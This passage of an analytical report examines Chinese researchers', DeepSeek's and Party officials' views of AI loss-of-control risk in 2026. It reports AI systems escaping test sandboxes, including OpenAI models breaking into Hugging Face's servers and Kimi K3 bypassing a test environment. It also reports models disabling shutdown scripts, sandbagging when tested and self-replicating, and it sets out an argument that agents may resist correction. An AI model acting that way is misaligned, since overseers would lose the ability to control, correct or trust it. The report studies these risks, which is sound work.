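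Lambert asked researchers about the economic upheaval AI might cause, its long-term social risks, how models ought to behave, and what might come after "simple AGI". Far fewer had developed opinions than he would expect in the United States. Even researchers who spoke excellent English reacted with "a simple confusion", as if the questions didn't apply to them. They saw their job as building the best model. One cited the writer Dan Wang's idea that engineers run China while lawyers run America.

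Xu met many researchers with the title of intern. Most were doctoral students who spend a year or two at a lab, with the same access to data and computing power as permanent staff. Their average age was in the mid-20s, and most had not studied abroad. When the visitors asked how they defined AGI, several people at different labs gave the same answer: "AGI is when the AI can replace me!" They were curious whether a machine could surpass its maker but didn't sound worried, and said they would happily do something else if it did.

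The people giving this definition do AI research, so an AI that could replace them could develop the next AI, which is the condition for recursive self-improvement. Many safety researchers expect the greatest danger at that point, but these researchers described it cheerfully. They may not have made the connection, or they may have expected things to go well. The identical wording also suggests a stock joke, and the labs had others. One Moonshot researcher told the visitors, half seriously, that AGI is the friends you make along the way. A screen in Zhipu's showroom permanently shows the company's progress towards AGI as 42%, a reference to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*.

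When the travellers asked directly about safety, researchers agreed that AI should not do bad things, but they thought it was the government's job to make sure of this.

A reader who commented on Lambert's post, and who claimed to work at one of the labs he had mentioned, was much more troubled. The reader wrote that building superintelligence requires people "mature enough to take responsibility for intelligence", but that in practice an engineering mindset and power often overwhelm broader thinking about society and morality. The reader also disputed Lambert's impression that Chinese labs get along well, and suggested that staff had not wanted to show their rivalries to a visitor. Nobody has confirmed who wrote the comment. Still, if staff hid something as harmless as rivalry, they could also have hidden their doubts about the technology.

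### Safety at a Beijing conference

In June, Knight went to a large AI conference in Zhongguancun, Beijing's technology district, with sessions on topics ranging from recursive self-improvement to humanoid robots. He said on WIRED's podcast *Uncanny Valley* that safety was a major theme at the conference and also came up a lot when he visited labs and companies.

The worries Knight describes are mostly practical. Many people in China had rushed to adopt agents such as OpenClaw and had then seen how they could go wrong. Researchers feared that hackers would misuse agents or that the agents themselves would get out of control. Some raised the possibility that high-speed AI trading systems that nobody fully understands could cause a sudden market crash. Knight thinks such accidents are more of a concern than AI taking over, and he found people in China less excited about AGI than Americans are.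 But he added that researchers in both countries worry about systems that improve themselves in unpredictable ways.

"Freaking out" is therefore stronger than Knight's own description on the podcast. Editors often write news headlines, so the phrase is poor evidence of anyone's state of mind.

Knight's most alarming example comes from Fudan, where a professor studies whether agents would copy themselves to other computers, seek out resources and adapt to escape control. According to Knight, the professor's work shows that models will do this "with a little bit of nudging". Such a result shows that the models are capable of this behaviour, but not that they would do it unprompted. The professor wants to work with American researchers on preventing it. This is a real worry about loss of control, though it comes from someone who chose to specialise in the subject.

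The best-known quotation from Knight's reporting comes from Stephen Casper, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who spoke at the conference, rather than a Chinese researcher. He told Knight that almost everyone in AI could agree that the field "doesn't need a Chernobyl moment". Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US* (2026) credited the remark only to "an MIT scientist". Under a headline about China's top experts, readers could easily mistake it for a Chinese warning. The organisers gave Casper a platform, which suggests that they took safety seriously, but his claim about what almost everyone thinks is not evidence of what his Chinese listeners thought.

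### Two weeks in July

Labenz went to China partly to test the American argument that safety rules are pointless because China doesn't care about safety. He devotes his second Cognitive Revolution episode about the trip to rebutting that argument, so he had a reason to notice people who do care. He paid for the trip himself, apart from about half a dozen meals, though Anthropic sponsors the episode.

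Labenz's most useful conversation was with a professor who has published extensively on AI safety. Labenz asked whether the professor's colleagues compared their "p(doom)", their estimates of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, over lunch. They didn't, and the professor seemed curious that Americans might. Labenz also asked whether they read *AI 2027*, an American scenario in which the United States and China race to build superhuman AI. The professor said no, because it was "too political".

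It isn't clear what "too political" meant. The professor may have thought it unwise for a Chinese academic to discuss a story about a contest between the two governments, or may have seen the scenario as geopolitics presented as science and not worth a researcher's time. Either way, the answer shows that someone can work on AI safety for years without the habits that American visitors associate with being worried, and a foreigner who listened for talk of doom over lunch would have overlooked this professor.

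Another professor explained why nobody Labenz met was trying to base an AI's values on Confucian thought. "We're all engineers," the professor said, and none of them had really studied philosophy. Lambert's young engineers may have struggled with his questions for the same reason.

According to Labenz, officials and researchers also seemed calm about open weights because they believed China could withdraw a dangerous model within its own borders, by pressuring cloud providers and removing the model from Chinese websites. Labenz thinks the authorities might even find an unregistered data centre through its electricity use. But he points out that no other government has this much control, so the model would remain available everywhere else. If an agent could copy itself across networks, as the Fudan professor fears, it would be out of Beijing's reach once it got to a foreign server.

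### What Liang Wenfeng told investors

Visitors mostly describe unnamed people, but the leaked DeepSeek transcript attributes four hours of talk, probably from May 2026, to one of the most important people in Chinese AI.

Earlier reports make the gist of the transcript credible. In May, The Next Web's *DeepSeek founder declares AGI as the goal as $10bn funding round advances* relayed a Bloomberg report that Liang had told prospective investors he would put AGI ahead of quick revenue and keep releasing open models. On 18 June, *DeepSeek's financing insider information exposed* (Liu, 2026) described a "four-hour meeting" already famous among investors. The transcript, which spread only in late July, matches both reports. The Chinese financial outlet Yicai then attributed the remarks to Liang, according to The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*, but Yicai was citing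 the transcript, so its story adds no independent support.

Some odd mistakes in the transcript make it less likely that a forger invented it to fit the earlier reports. In The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*, which despite its title translates only selected questions and answers, an investor asks about a coding agent reaching the "MILES/office level". Liang replies that the "office" target is fairly certain but the "MIS" target isn't. The Low Down explains "MILES/MIS" as software that DeepSeek uses for training, which makes little sense as a level for an agent to reach. More likely, speech-recognition software misheard the names of two Anthropic models, Opus as "office" and Mythos as "MILES" or "MIS".

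A forger would have little reason to invent such errors, so they suggest that someone used software to transcribe a real recording. They also mean that any given word may be wrong. The Low Down warns that Liang has not confirmed the recording. DeepSeek did not immediately respond when Fan and Li asked about it for *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (2026). Liang's reported frustration with the online posts fits a genuine leak slightly better than a fake, although a fake would also have annoyed him.

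In the transcript, Liang says AGI is DeepSeek's goal. He thinks today's agents are limited because they can't keep learning on the job as a new employee would. If DeepSeek solves that problem, he expects general intelligence to follow easily. He wants each DeepSeek model to be useful first to DeepSeek itself, so that it speeds up work on the next one, and calls this the fastest route to AGI. At present, he says, AI helps only "in tandem with people". When an investor asks whether there will be a critical point, he says no, but he expects progress to become non-linear as AI accelerates AI research.

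Liang told investors he hopes AGI will develop the next version of the model and, once robots are good enough, the next robot. This is a plan for recursive self-improvement, and he presented it as a reason for confidence. Like Xu's interns, he defines success partly as AI that can do his company's own work.

Liang does not say how people would check what such a system builds. Neither he nor any investor mentions alignment, loss of control or dangerous misuse in the circulated text. He often speaks of restraint, but he means accepting a reasonable profit and leaving some markets to others. The closest he comes to discussing safety is when he talks about hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up. He thinks better training can solve it, but he treats it as a product problem and not a priority.

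The transcript is decent evidence that safety isn't central to how Liang explains DeepSeek, and better evidence that his investors weren't worried about it, since none of them asked. Liang was raising money, and few founders would volunteer that their product might escape control. DeepSeek has also reportedly run safety tests it didn't publish, so he may care about dangers he didn't mention. But he had four hours and spent part of them on AI that builds its own successor, when it would have been natural to mention the risks.

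The evidence that Liang really wants AGI is much stronger. The Low Down reports that he put up 40% of the funding round himself. Fan and Li put the round at $7 billion, so his share would be about $2.8 billion, or a sixth of his estimated fortune before the round. ChinaTalk finds his conviction hard to doubt for this reason. The investment also served his own interests, since it preserved his stake in a company whose rising value has more than doubled his wealth. But someone who only wanted to get rich could have promised investors revenue sooner.

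### Why the accounts differ

The accounts seem to conflict largely because the visitors meant different things by risk. Lambert asked about social and philosophical questions and got little response. Knight heard about engineering problems such as hacking, unreliable agents and market crashes. An engineer baffled by a question about the future of humanity may still have plenty to say about an agent that deletes the wrong files. The accounts are much closer on AI taking over. Lambert and Xu don't report anyone raising it, and Knight thinks it was not the main concern.

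The setting also explains much of the difference in what these visitors heard. Knight's conference had sessions on agent safety and invited foreign safety researchers, so it attracted people interested in the subject. Labenz attended the launch of a safety hub. Lambert and Xu asked to meet the people who train models, and training teams anywhere would probably include fewer safety specialists. But Knight said that safety came up at labs and companies too, so the setting can't explain everything. Agents were spreading quickly, and some engineers may have become more concerned in the month or so after the spring tour. Knight may also have met different staff, or more senior ones.

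Rank probably matters less than what a researcher works on. The interns who joked about being replaced were junior, and the best-known Chinese scientists who warn of catastrophe are senior. But Liang is as senior as anyone in Chinese AI, and he apparently described self-improving AI without mentioning danger. A doctoral student in the Fudan professor's lab would spend every day on agents that escape control. Young engineers at a company have also had less time to form opinions and have more work to finish. Xu saw people working through a national holiday, and one researcher hosted the visitors for two days despite having a fever.

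Language is a weak explanation for the confusion. Xu found that the researchers could discuss technical topics in English without much trouble, and Lambert noticed the confusion most clearly in long conversations with fluent speakers. But someone who knows the English for "reinforcement learning" can still struggle to follow a discussion of moral responsibility, so interviews in Chinese would be a better test.

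Western ideas about AI risk are also known in China. According to AI Frontiers, when Dario Amodei published a long essay on the dangers of powerful AI in January 2026, the popular WeChat account AI Era posted a faithful summary the next day. Labenz heard of a large Chinese technology company that uses an agent to read American safety discussions and write a daily report on them. Afra Wang's *Topology of “China AI”* profiles an engineer at one of China's largest technology companies who debates on LessWrong before driving to work. He had studied in California, which makes him unusual among the people Xu met, but he shows that Lambert's description doesn't fit everyone.

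Politeness could have distorted every account, though not always in the same direction. Hosts who want a pleasant visit may avoid gloomy subjects with one guest and stress safety to another who obviously cares about it, as Labenz did. The guests were polite too. Xu's group decided not to ask whether any labs used smuggled chips, because they had "no interest in being naughty guests". When both sides avoid awkward subjects, they may wrongly believe they talked frankly.

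### Modesty, caution or the government's job

Lambert first attributed the engineers' silence to "extreme humility" and said they didn't want to comment on issues they weren't informed about. On 7 May he revised the passage to say that humility could play a part, but that their silence also came from growing up in a system that discourages debate about how society should change, and in which they had learned to succeed.

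Xu gives more weight to the division of roles. He says the researchers regard safety as the government's responsibility, a view he calls "quintessentially Confucian in some ways". He also thinks it is a sensible response to their situation. A worried engineer in California can write an essay, go on a podcast or lobby a lawmaker, but ordinary researchers in China have no comparable way to influence policy, so Xu asks why they would spend time and energy on it. Afra Wang, who was also on the trip, described the researchers' way of working as "monastic intensity".

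Lambert writes in his post that the engineers also shrugged off questions about business, saying it wasn't their problem, whereas he finds American researchers obsessed with funding, computing power and data suppliers. Commercial gossip is rarely dangerous in China, so fear can't be the whole reason for the silence. A narrow view of their own jobs explains why the engineers shrugged off both kinds of question.

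But modesty alone doesn't explain why the researchers were so sure that safety was the government's job. On a separate trip, Labenz reached an explanation much like Xu's. His best guess is that companies and officials both see setting standards as the government's role, and that a company publishing its own might seem to be overstepping. He reports that companies deal with the internet regulator every week, and sometimes every day, so staff have a specific institution in mind when they leave safety to the state.

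If engineers keep quiet because they feel uninformed, courses, papers and conferences could lead some of them to advocate caution. If they keep quiet because they think the question is the state's responsibility, better information might leave them more worried but no more vocal, and their labs would change course mainly when officials told them to. But Chinese regulation doesn't yet cover loss of control, so engineers who defer to the state may be relying on it to solve a problem that it hasn't assigned to anyone.

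Political caution is still part of the explanation. Meta's purchase of Manus collapsed on the first day of the spring tour's programme, which would have reminded everyone that dealings with foreigners can go wrong. Lambert's questions about unemployment and how society should change were also more sensitive than a question about rogue agents. Caution therefore explains silence about jobs or regulation fairly well, but it explains silence about loss of control less well, because Chinese scientists warn about that in public without apparent trouble. An engineer might still find it simplest and safest to avoid the whole subject by looking puzzled.

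### Are people more worried in private?

None of these accounts shows anyone expressing more alarm in private than in public. Scientists may even express more alarm in public. Andrew Yao and Zeng Yi speak openly of existential danger, while the safety professor who talked to Labenz under a promise of anonymity said that colleagues don't discuss the odds of doom. But these are different people, and measuring the gap would require comparing what the same person says in both settings, which is impossible with anonymous reports.

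Liang is the only one whose private and public remarks we can compare, and he says almost nothing in public. In the transcript he sounds ambitious and relaxed, with no sign of a fear that he hides from the public. But he was speaking to investors, and would be unlikely to confide such a fear to them.

The accounts don't rule out that a sizeable minority of engineers worry about losing control of AI. Xu's 85% figure refers to labs, not to the people in them, and the visitors met whoever was available and willing to talk. Suppose that 20% of lab researchers seriously worried about losing control of AI, but only a quarter of those would admit it to a foreign guest. Visitors would then hear the worry from 5% of the people they asked. If they asked 40 researchers chosen at random, they would expect to hear it from two, and there would be a 13% chance (0.95⁴⁰) of hearing it from nobody. They could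 reasonably report that few engineers think about losing control, even though one in five seriously worried about it.

The visitors would write the same if only 5% were worried and all of them spoke freely. The spring tour is therefore good evidence that few young model builders openly express worry, but it can't show how many hide it. An anonymous commenter, who may have been a lab employee, did object to the engineering mindset after the visitors had gone home.

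## How does the Communist Party leadership describe the danger?

Engineers at Chinese labs told visitors that AI safety was the government's job. If they meant it, the Party leadership's beliefs matter more than the engineers' own. The leadership spoke about the danger several times in 2026, but mostly in words too vague to show which dangers it feared.

### Xi's speech in Shanghai

On 17 July 2026 Xi Jinping gave the opening speech at WAIC, his first appearance there. He asked four questions about AI, starting with how people should get along with machines that think, and devoted one of his four main points to safety. Xiao Qian, deputy director of CISS, the Tsinghua centre for security and strategy, quotes the speech in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). Xi called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and urged countries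 to "ensure that AI is always under human control".

Premier Li Qiang had already called human control a red line at Davos in January 2024, according to Concordia AI's *2024 in Review*, and he repeated the demand at WAIC in 2025. Xi's speech added the word *shikong* (失控), "loss of control". In *Forum*, a set of specialists' comments on Stanford University's DigiChina site, Arcesati calls this Xi's first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. Xi had given a warning at a Politburo study session in January, but it was about future technologies in general. Outsiders see only summaries of those sessions, so he may have said the same about AI in private.

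Xi also gave safety a more prominent place than usual. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group notes that Chinese leaders used to leave it to the end of their remarks or mention it only out of duty. She offers two explanations for the change. Officials could treat the dangers of the most advanced AI as distant while Chinese models lagged, but they no longer can. China also wants to lead global AI governance, so it has to engage with other countries' worries. Xi was addressing domestic and foreign audiences at once, so the speech alone can't show which motive was stronger.

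### Inherent and secondary risks

Xi told his listeners to pay close attention to AI's "inherent and secondary" risks. The Chinese words mean roughly "arising from within" (内生) and "derived" (衍生). Inherent risks are probably those that come from the AI system itself, such as a model behaving in ways its developers didn't intend, while secondary risks come from how people use the system or how it changes society, such as fraud or unemployment. Arcesati sees the distinction as a sign that Xi might be worried about flaws in the design of models.

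Other people in the Party press divide the risks differently. Zhang Hongshi, head of the Guangxi Academy of Social Sciences, quoted Xi's sentence in People's Daily on 1 December 2026 and listed hallucination, data misuse and deepfakes as examples of "inherent and application risks". He classed harm to public safety from systems that escape control as a secondary risk, along with harm from malicious misuse.

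This could fit the natural reading, since loss of control could start inside a system and do its damage outside it. But Zhang listed deepfakes, which people make, with hallucination. If the head of a provincial academy can sort the dangers this way in the Party's main newspaper, the word "inherent" is weak evidence that Xi fears misaligned AI.

### Rogue systems or social order?

Two days after the speech, an official commentary on the website of *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, explained Xi's comparison of AI to a horse that must run both fast and steadily. Its examples of risk were biased algorithms, "information cocoons" that trap people in a single point of view, and the abuse of data. They did not include losing control of an AI system. This supports the view that the leadership mainly fears for the social order. Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* ("Xi's great fear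 of AI"), likewise considers China's pursuit of AI inseparable from the need to preserve the Party's control.

Arcesati points to another possible meaning of "human control". The day before the speech, *Qiushi* published an essay that, taken at face value, extended the idea to preserving people's judgement, subjectivity and power. By that definition, people who let chatbots think for them have lost some control, even if the chatbots work exactly as their developers intended. She concludes that it isn't clear whether China's leaders worry about alignment as international safety researchers understand it.

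But the Party press does understand that worry. On 24 July, *Qiushi*'s website published a commentary under the byline Zhong Yan on who should take the blame if AI gets out of control. Zhong described how two OpenAI models broke out of a hacking test that month. The models were supposed to have no direct internet access, but they found a way online, guessed that the model-sharing platform Hugging Face might hold material about the test, and broke into its servers. Zhong compared them to a student who climbs out of an exam to search the teacher's drawers for the answers.

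Zhong explained the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It turns the whole Earth into paperclips, removing obstacles without malice. Zhong added that a system could combine hundreds or thousands of small steps into a plan its designers never imagined, so making each instruction safe would not guarantee a safe result. This is the core of the alignment problem, and a Western safety researcher would probably accept Zhong's explanation. Zhong also cited sceptics, but wrote that more and more people see loss of control as a real risk. Zhong's piece is a website commentary, however, and has far less authority than a speech by Xi.

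A month earlier, *Red Flag Manuscript*, another Party magazine from *Qiushi*'s publisher, had run a much more dismissive article by Yang Jianlei. Yang wrote that AI was a tool without consciousness or values of its own, and that panic about machines replacing people clouded judgment and could lead to strategic mistakes. The editors presented the article as one of three scholars' views for readers to consider. The Party press therefore had no single line in mid-2026 on whether AI could have dangerous goals.

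A leadership that cared only about its own power would still have a reason to prevent loss of control, because an AI that nobody can control is also one the Party can't control. But an AI could also threaten the Party while remaining under human control, for example by helping a dissident write pamphlets. Leaders could therefore give much the same speeches whether they feared rogue systems or political disorder, but what they fund and forbid should differ. Leaders who feared misalignment would fund research on deceptive models and block the release of models that failed tests for deception, while leaders who feared disorder would concentrate on content, registration and surveillance.

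In May 2026, China's internet regulator and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that developers must get better at detecting, interrupting and blocking improper behaviour by agents and at recovering from it. Users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions, and the guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk. These are engineering requirements and have little to do with censorship. But they seem designed for agents that malfunction, and an agent that hid its behaviour would be much harder to interrupt.

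### The AI Safety Governance Framework

The national AI Safety Governance Framework, a technical document, contains the most explicit official language about loss of control. The standards committee TC260 writes it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration and updates it every year.

The AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0, from September 2024, says it cannot rule out a future AI that would obtain outside resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and that might compete with people for control. Version 2.0, released a year later, adds that AI might first make a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence. It also adds the principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". The Straits Times reports that an expert commentary on the regulator's website said the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival and development.

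An official could approve the phrase "could not rule out" whether they thought the chance was one in a thousand or one in two. The framework also covers many other risks. The Carnegie Endowment says version 2.0 adds a discussion of falling demand for traditional labour and a warning that open-source models will make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. Carnegie calls the proposed countermeasures to the open-source risks "unsatisfying".

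TC260 released version 3.0 in September 2026, shortly before Xi travelled to Washington. Concordia AI reported on 10 September that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control, along with AI-related biological risks. The passages about self-copying and sudden leaps come from versions 1.0 and 2.0, and the wording of version 3.0 may differ.

The framework has limited legal weight. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, written about version 2.0, explains that the regulator had grown cautious about issuing binding rules and used the annual updates to keep its influence. Binding rules may follow. Meng Fanzhe wrote in People's Daily in August 2026 that the state had commissioned a mandatory national standard for basic agent safety, and a Chinese diplomat told the UN that month that work on broader AI legislation was speeding up.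 If the mandatory standard requires tests for loss of control, it will be better evidence of official concern than any wording in the framework.

### "Fearmongering" and the spy chief's essay

On 10 September 2026 the website of Guangming Daily, a state newspaper, republished a Global Times story about three Anthropic researchers who had warned that out-of-control AI could destroy humanity within the decade. *2026*, a post on Cowhig's translation blog, gives the story's opening, which reports the warning without mockery (Cowhig, 2026). Two days later Amodei called for a slowdown, which the foreign ministry dismissed as "fearmongering".

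State media had therefore passed on an extreme version of the warning without apparent difficulty just before Amodei published his essay. This supports Sheehan and Zhuang's suggestion that Beijing objected mainly to the essay's support for chip controls. But "fearmongering" is an odd word for an objection to chip controls. The ministry may have chosen it to discredit the whole essay, or because its diplomats really think the warnings are exaggerated.

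On 13 September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay about AI. According to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), an opinion column, his main worry was that deepfakes, influence operations and "cognitive warfare" (attempts to manipulate how people think) could ruin social stability. He ranked cyberthreats second and did not mention human extinction. He also wrote that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical information infrastructure. The News International's *China’s spy chief reveals growing fears over AI’s impact on communist party* (2026) describes the essay as a warning of an immediate risk to the Party's hold on power.

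Chen's essay is good evidence of what the Ministry of State Security fears, but weaker evidence about the leadership as a whole. His job is to protect the Party from spies and subversion, and he sees most subjects in that light. In an April essay in *Qiushi*, he had sorted the threats to China into six groups, including foreign-backed subversion, separatism and espionage (Trivium China, 2026). He treated AI there as part of the contest between great powers, and cited its use in the war involving the United States, Israel and Iran. Extinction isn't part of Chen's job, so his not mentioning it is weak evidence about whether he or Xi believes in the danger.

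### The *Qiushi* essay of November

On 16 November *Qiushi* published an essay warning that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI that has goals at odds with human expectations and could threaten human survival. In an intelligence explosion, AI repeatedly improves itself, faster each time. jacquesthibs reports that Sheehan considers the essay's language on existential risk the strongest yet in so authoritative an outlet.

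*Qiushi* belongs to the Party's Central Committee, and officials read it to learn what the leadership wants. An article's authority depends heavily on its author. Officials treat Xi's speeches in the journal as instructions. Essays by ministers such as Chen show what a powerful ministry thinks. Pieces by scholars and editors show that the journal's editors consider a view acceptable, and perhaps useful, but not that the leadership has adopted it.

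jacquesthibs credits the warning to the journal in his summary of the essay and names no individual author. He would surely have led with the name if Xi or another Politburo member had signed it, so some readers may see the warning as the journal's own view and not as a shift in policy. The essay also did not call for slowing down.

There are other reasons to doubt that policy has changed. The governance framework had already described a sudden leap in intelligence a year earlier, so the idea was new to *Qiushi* but not to the state. The translation may also be too strong. Some Chinese readers understand the term (智能爆发) more loosely as an "intelligence burst", which could mean only very fast progress. And when Zhang Hongshi set out the risks in *People's Daily* two weeks later, he didn't mention human survival. A new policy would normally be followed by many articles repeating the phrase.

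Even so, the essay shows that the subject did not become taboo after the foreign ministry accused an American of "fearmongering." Two months later, *Qiushi*'s editors published a warning at least as frightening as the American's.

### How officials can accept the risk and reject the proposal

An official can believe that AI could escape control and still oppose a slowdown without contradicting himself. He might think the danger is decades away, or that it is close but good rules would reduce it more than a slower pace would. Or he might agree that everyone should slow down, but not on terms that an American company wrote.

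The terms of a slowdown matter a great deal to the country that is behind. Suppose Chinese models are six months behind American ones and both countries halve their pace. The gap in capability stays the same, but China now needs a year to reach today's American level, so the American lead lasts twice as long. If Washington also withholds chips, the lead lasts even longer. A Chinese official who was terrified of losing control of AI could still refuse that deal and ask for a fairer one. But Beijing has not publicly asked for one, so outsiders don't know how it would respond to an offer without chip controls.

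Chinese commentators usually argue instead that governance should make slowing down unnecessary. After explaining how AI could escape control, Zhong Yan wrote that the answer was certainly not to refuse to develop or use AI, but to govern it faster. This responds to people who want to stop AI, few of whom hold power, but it doesn't explain why governance should be able to keep up with AI at its present speed. *Qiushi*'s commentator on the swift horse made a slightly better argument, that steadiness without speed is stagnation and speed without steadiness is reckless, but someone who wants to slow down a little would agree with both points.

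Zhong also blamed the OpenAI incident on America's market-led approach, which he said gave too little weight to safety. If loss of control is an American failure, the remedy is American regulation, and China has no need to slow down. Meng Fanzhe went further in People's Daily and used the same incident to promote Chinese models. Closed models had refused to help analyse the attack because of their safeguards, so Hugging Face's engineers used Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.2. Meng argued that risks are easier to find when more people can inspect the code.

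That argument works better for ordinary software than for AI, because nobody can tell what a model will do by reading its billions of parameters. Chinese models have this problem too. The Straits Times reports that in August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 bypassed the environment in which Britain's AI Security Institute was testing it.

Beijing accepts some kinds of delay. Schaefer, who leads research on technology policy at the consultancy Trivium China, links the government's tighter regulations and its willingness to slow model releases to a belief that the AI contest will last a decade. A government that believes this can accept holding back a model for a few months, but it would be much less willing to let a rival decide when. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) similarly describes Chinese policymakers as largely seeing AI as powerful but governable.

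### What Xi and Trump agreed

Xi and Trump discussed AI at three meetings in 2026.

| Meeting | Reported agreement | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Start an official dialogue on AI | Xiao |
| Washington, September | Hold a dialogue on AI and open a channel for reporting incidents | The White House |
| Shenzhen, November | "Joint guardrails" for AI, and people to stay involved in military decisions | Trump and his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent |

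Before the first agreement, the two governments had held no official talks on AI since May 2024, according to Xiao. According to Fudan University (2026), the May meeting moved discussion of AI into a more pragmatic framework. But the September announcement of a dialogue repeated much of what the two leaders had promised in May, which suggests slow progress in between.

The November agreement is the vaguest. Trump said that he and Xi "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails", so the guardrails did not exist yet. jacquesthibs notes that China's record of the meeting is short and adds little detail. The reported terms do not limit how capable AI may become or how quickly companies may develop it.

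The incident channel is more concrete, though it depends on what each side counts as an incident. Both governments would presumably report an agent that broke into a power company. They are much less certain to tell each other that one of their own models had deceived its developers in a laboratory, even though that kind of incident would give the earliest warning of loss of control.

Xiao, writing before the September summit, complained that Beijing had not publicly said what it wanted from the talks, which left Americans to propose much of the agenda. She expected the talks to make progress first on preventing misuse by criminals and terrorists. Loss of control would fall under malfunctions of advanced systems, for which she suggested shared testing methods and a regular technical working group.

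Beijing's choice of delegates may show how serious it is about AI talks with the United States. Hart, a China analyst quoted in Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026), says that during the Biden administration China often sent foreign ministry officials without technical expertise and used the talks mainly to gather information about the United States. She would take it as a sign that the talks are serious if China sent technical experts. This is a sensible test, although technical experts would also be better at gathering information.

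### Do officials follow the scientists or lead them?

The leadership's ideas about the danger came from scientists. Gao Wen, Huang Tiejun and their co-authors wrote about self-improving AGI and catastrophe in 2021, three years before the governance framework first mentioned AI that copies itself and seeks power. The Carnegie Endowment suggested in 2025 that the experts behind CnAISDA had influenced a speech by Xi. The borrowing continues in Zhang Hongshi's People's Daily article, which repeats Zhou Bowen's two best-known ideas without mentioning him. Zhang wants safety to develop in step with AI technology and to be built into AI systems instead of added from outside.

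Some of the people who carry ideas from research to government work in both. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* describes a report whose four authors have ties to CAICT, to an industry alliance and to two ministries, including the Ministry of Public Security. They cite recent foreign research on how users bypass models' safeguards. However, Geopolitechs finds that many of China's lively academic debates about AI governance seem to have little influence on policy.

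Once Xi has spoken, the leadership decides which questions people discuss. Within a week of his speech, the overseas edition of People's Daily began a series in which experts answered his four questions one at a time. A Party magazine in Jiangsu province did much the same in August. A count of Chinese articles on living with thinking machines would show a sudden increase in July 2026, but most of it would come from editors responding to the speech.

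Tang Shiqi, dean of international studies at Peking University, took up Xi's question in the Jiangsu magazine. He wrote that AI already reasons better than people do, and asked whether humanity could avoid giving up its place as the ruler of the world. He thought creativity and moral feeling still gave people an advantage, but refused to promise that it would last. He also warned that AI learns from human behaviour, including deception and war, and that relations with it would be "complicated and dangerous" until people treated each other better.

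The evidence that the leadership restricts what scientists may say is weaker. In February 2026 China Daily printed Zeng Yi's call to slow down under the headline "Better slow than sorry". After September's rebuke, the experts in Global Times criticised the American appeals. That looks like a limit taking effect, but those experts are different people from Zeng. A better test would be whether a state newspaper prints Zeng's next call to slow down.

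## Is there only a short time in which to align powerful agents?

Zeng wants to slow down because he thinks it could take decades to give a superintelligence reasons to protect people. The window argument about agents is similar. If agents become uncontrollable before developers learn to align them, people will lose the chance to fix their mistakes.

### The argument in steps

1. People can correct an agent only while they can detect its faults and make changes that last.
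2. Agents are quickly becoming more capable.
3. Reliable alignment takes a long time to develop.
4. A sufficiently capable agent with the wrong goals may resist correction.
5. Developers must therefore finish the alignment work before agents reach that level.

Almost any long task gives an agent a reason to keep running, because it can't finish the task after someone switches it off. Premise 4 therefore doesn't require an agent to fear death. Retraining raises a similar problem, because an agent with a new goal would stop pursuing the old one. Developers can try to train agents to accept interruption, so Premise 4 is only that an agent *may* resist.

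Premises 1 and 4 are enough to show that alignment should come before dangerous capability, but whether time is short depends on how premise 2 compares with premise 3. Someone who expects agents to improve slowly could accept 1 and 4 without feeling any urgency. The conclusion also leaves open whether to speed up safety work or slow down the development of agents.

### Who in China makes the argument

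No known public statement by a Chinese scientist, company head or official contains all five steps. One may exist in Chinese, since English-language sources cover only a small part of what these people write.

Zeng comes close, but he talks about superintelligence rather than agents and sets no deadline. The most urgent recent statement came from Zhang Hongjiang, an investor who founded BAAI in 2018. In Yicai Global's September 2026 article *Far Greater Priority Should be Given to AI Security, Insider Says*, he says capabilities are growing at a frightening pace and that developers should put more effort into testing than into new capabilities. "This is what we should start doing today," he said. He was struck that the OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face had no malicious design behind it. But breaking rules without realising the risks is not the same as resisting correction, so he stops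 short of premise 4.

Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), a Fudan University team that studies whether AI can copy itself, come closest to using the word "window". They write in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* that their findings offer "a crucial time buffer" for countries to agree on rules, but they don't estimate how long it will last.

Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the UN, said in 2023 that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". In a Shanghai speech that MIRI quotes, Xi mentioned AI's "staggering speed" and urged countries to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Xi accepts premise 2, but constantly refining measures sounds like an ongoing process, without the deadline in the window argument.

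TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the latest version of the national governance framework, comes closer than either of them. Its preface says AI has begun to accelerate its own progress through recursive self-improvement, and that people should watch whether this outpaces their ability to foresee and control it. The framework later cites industry reports of models that disabled the scripts meant to shut them down, and of others that deliberately did worse when they noticed they were being tested. It adds that as models become more autonomous, such behaviour could let them evade human intervention and make safety tests less reliable.

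So premises 1, 2 and 4 appear in an official Chinese document. But the document makes promoting innovation its first priority, and its opening sections don't say that any safety work must be finished before agents reach a particular level.

Others reject the urgency. According to Concordia AI, the government think tank CAICT ranks dangers by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology behind them. Under the last criterion, a danger from immature technology gets low priority until the technology matures, which may be too late if the window argument is right.

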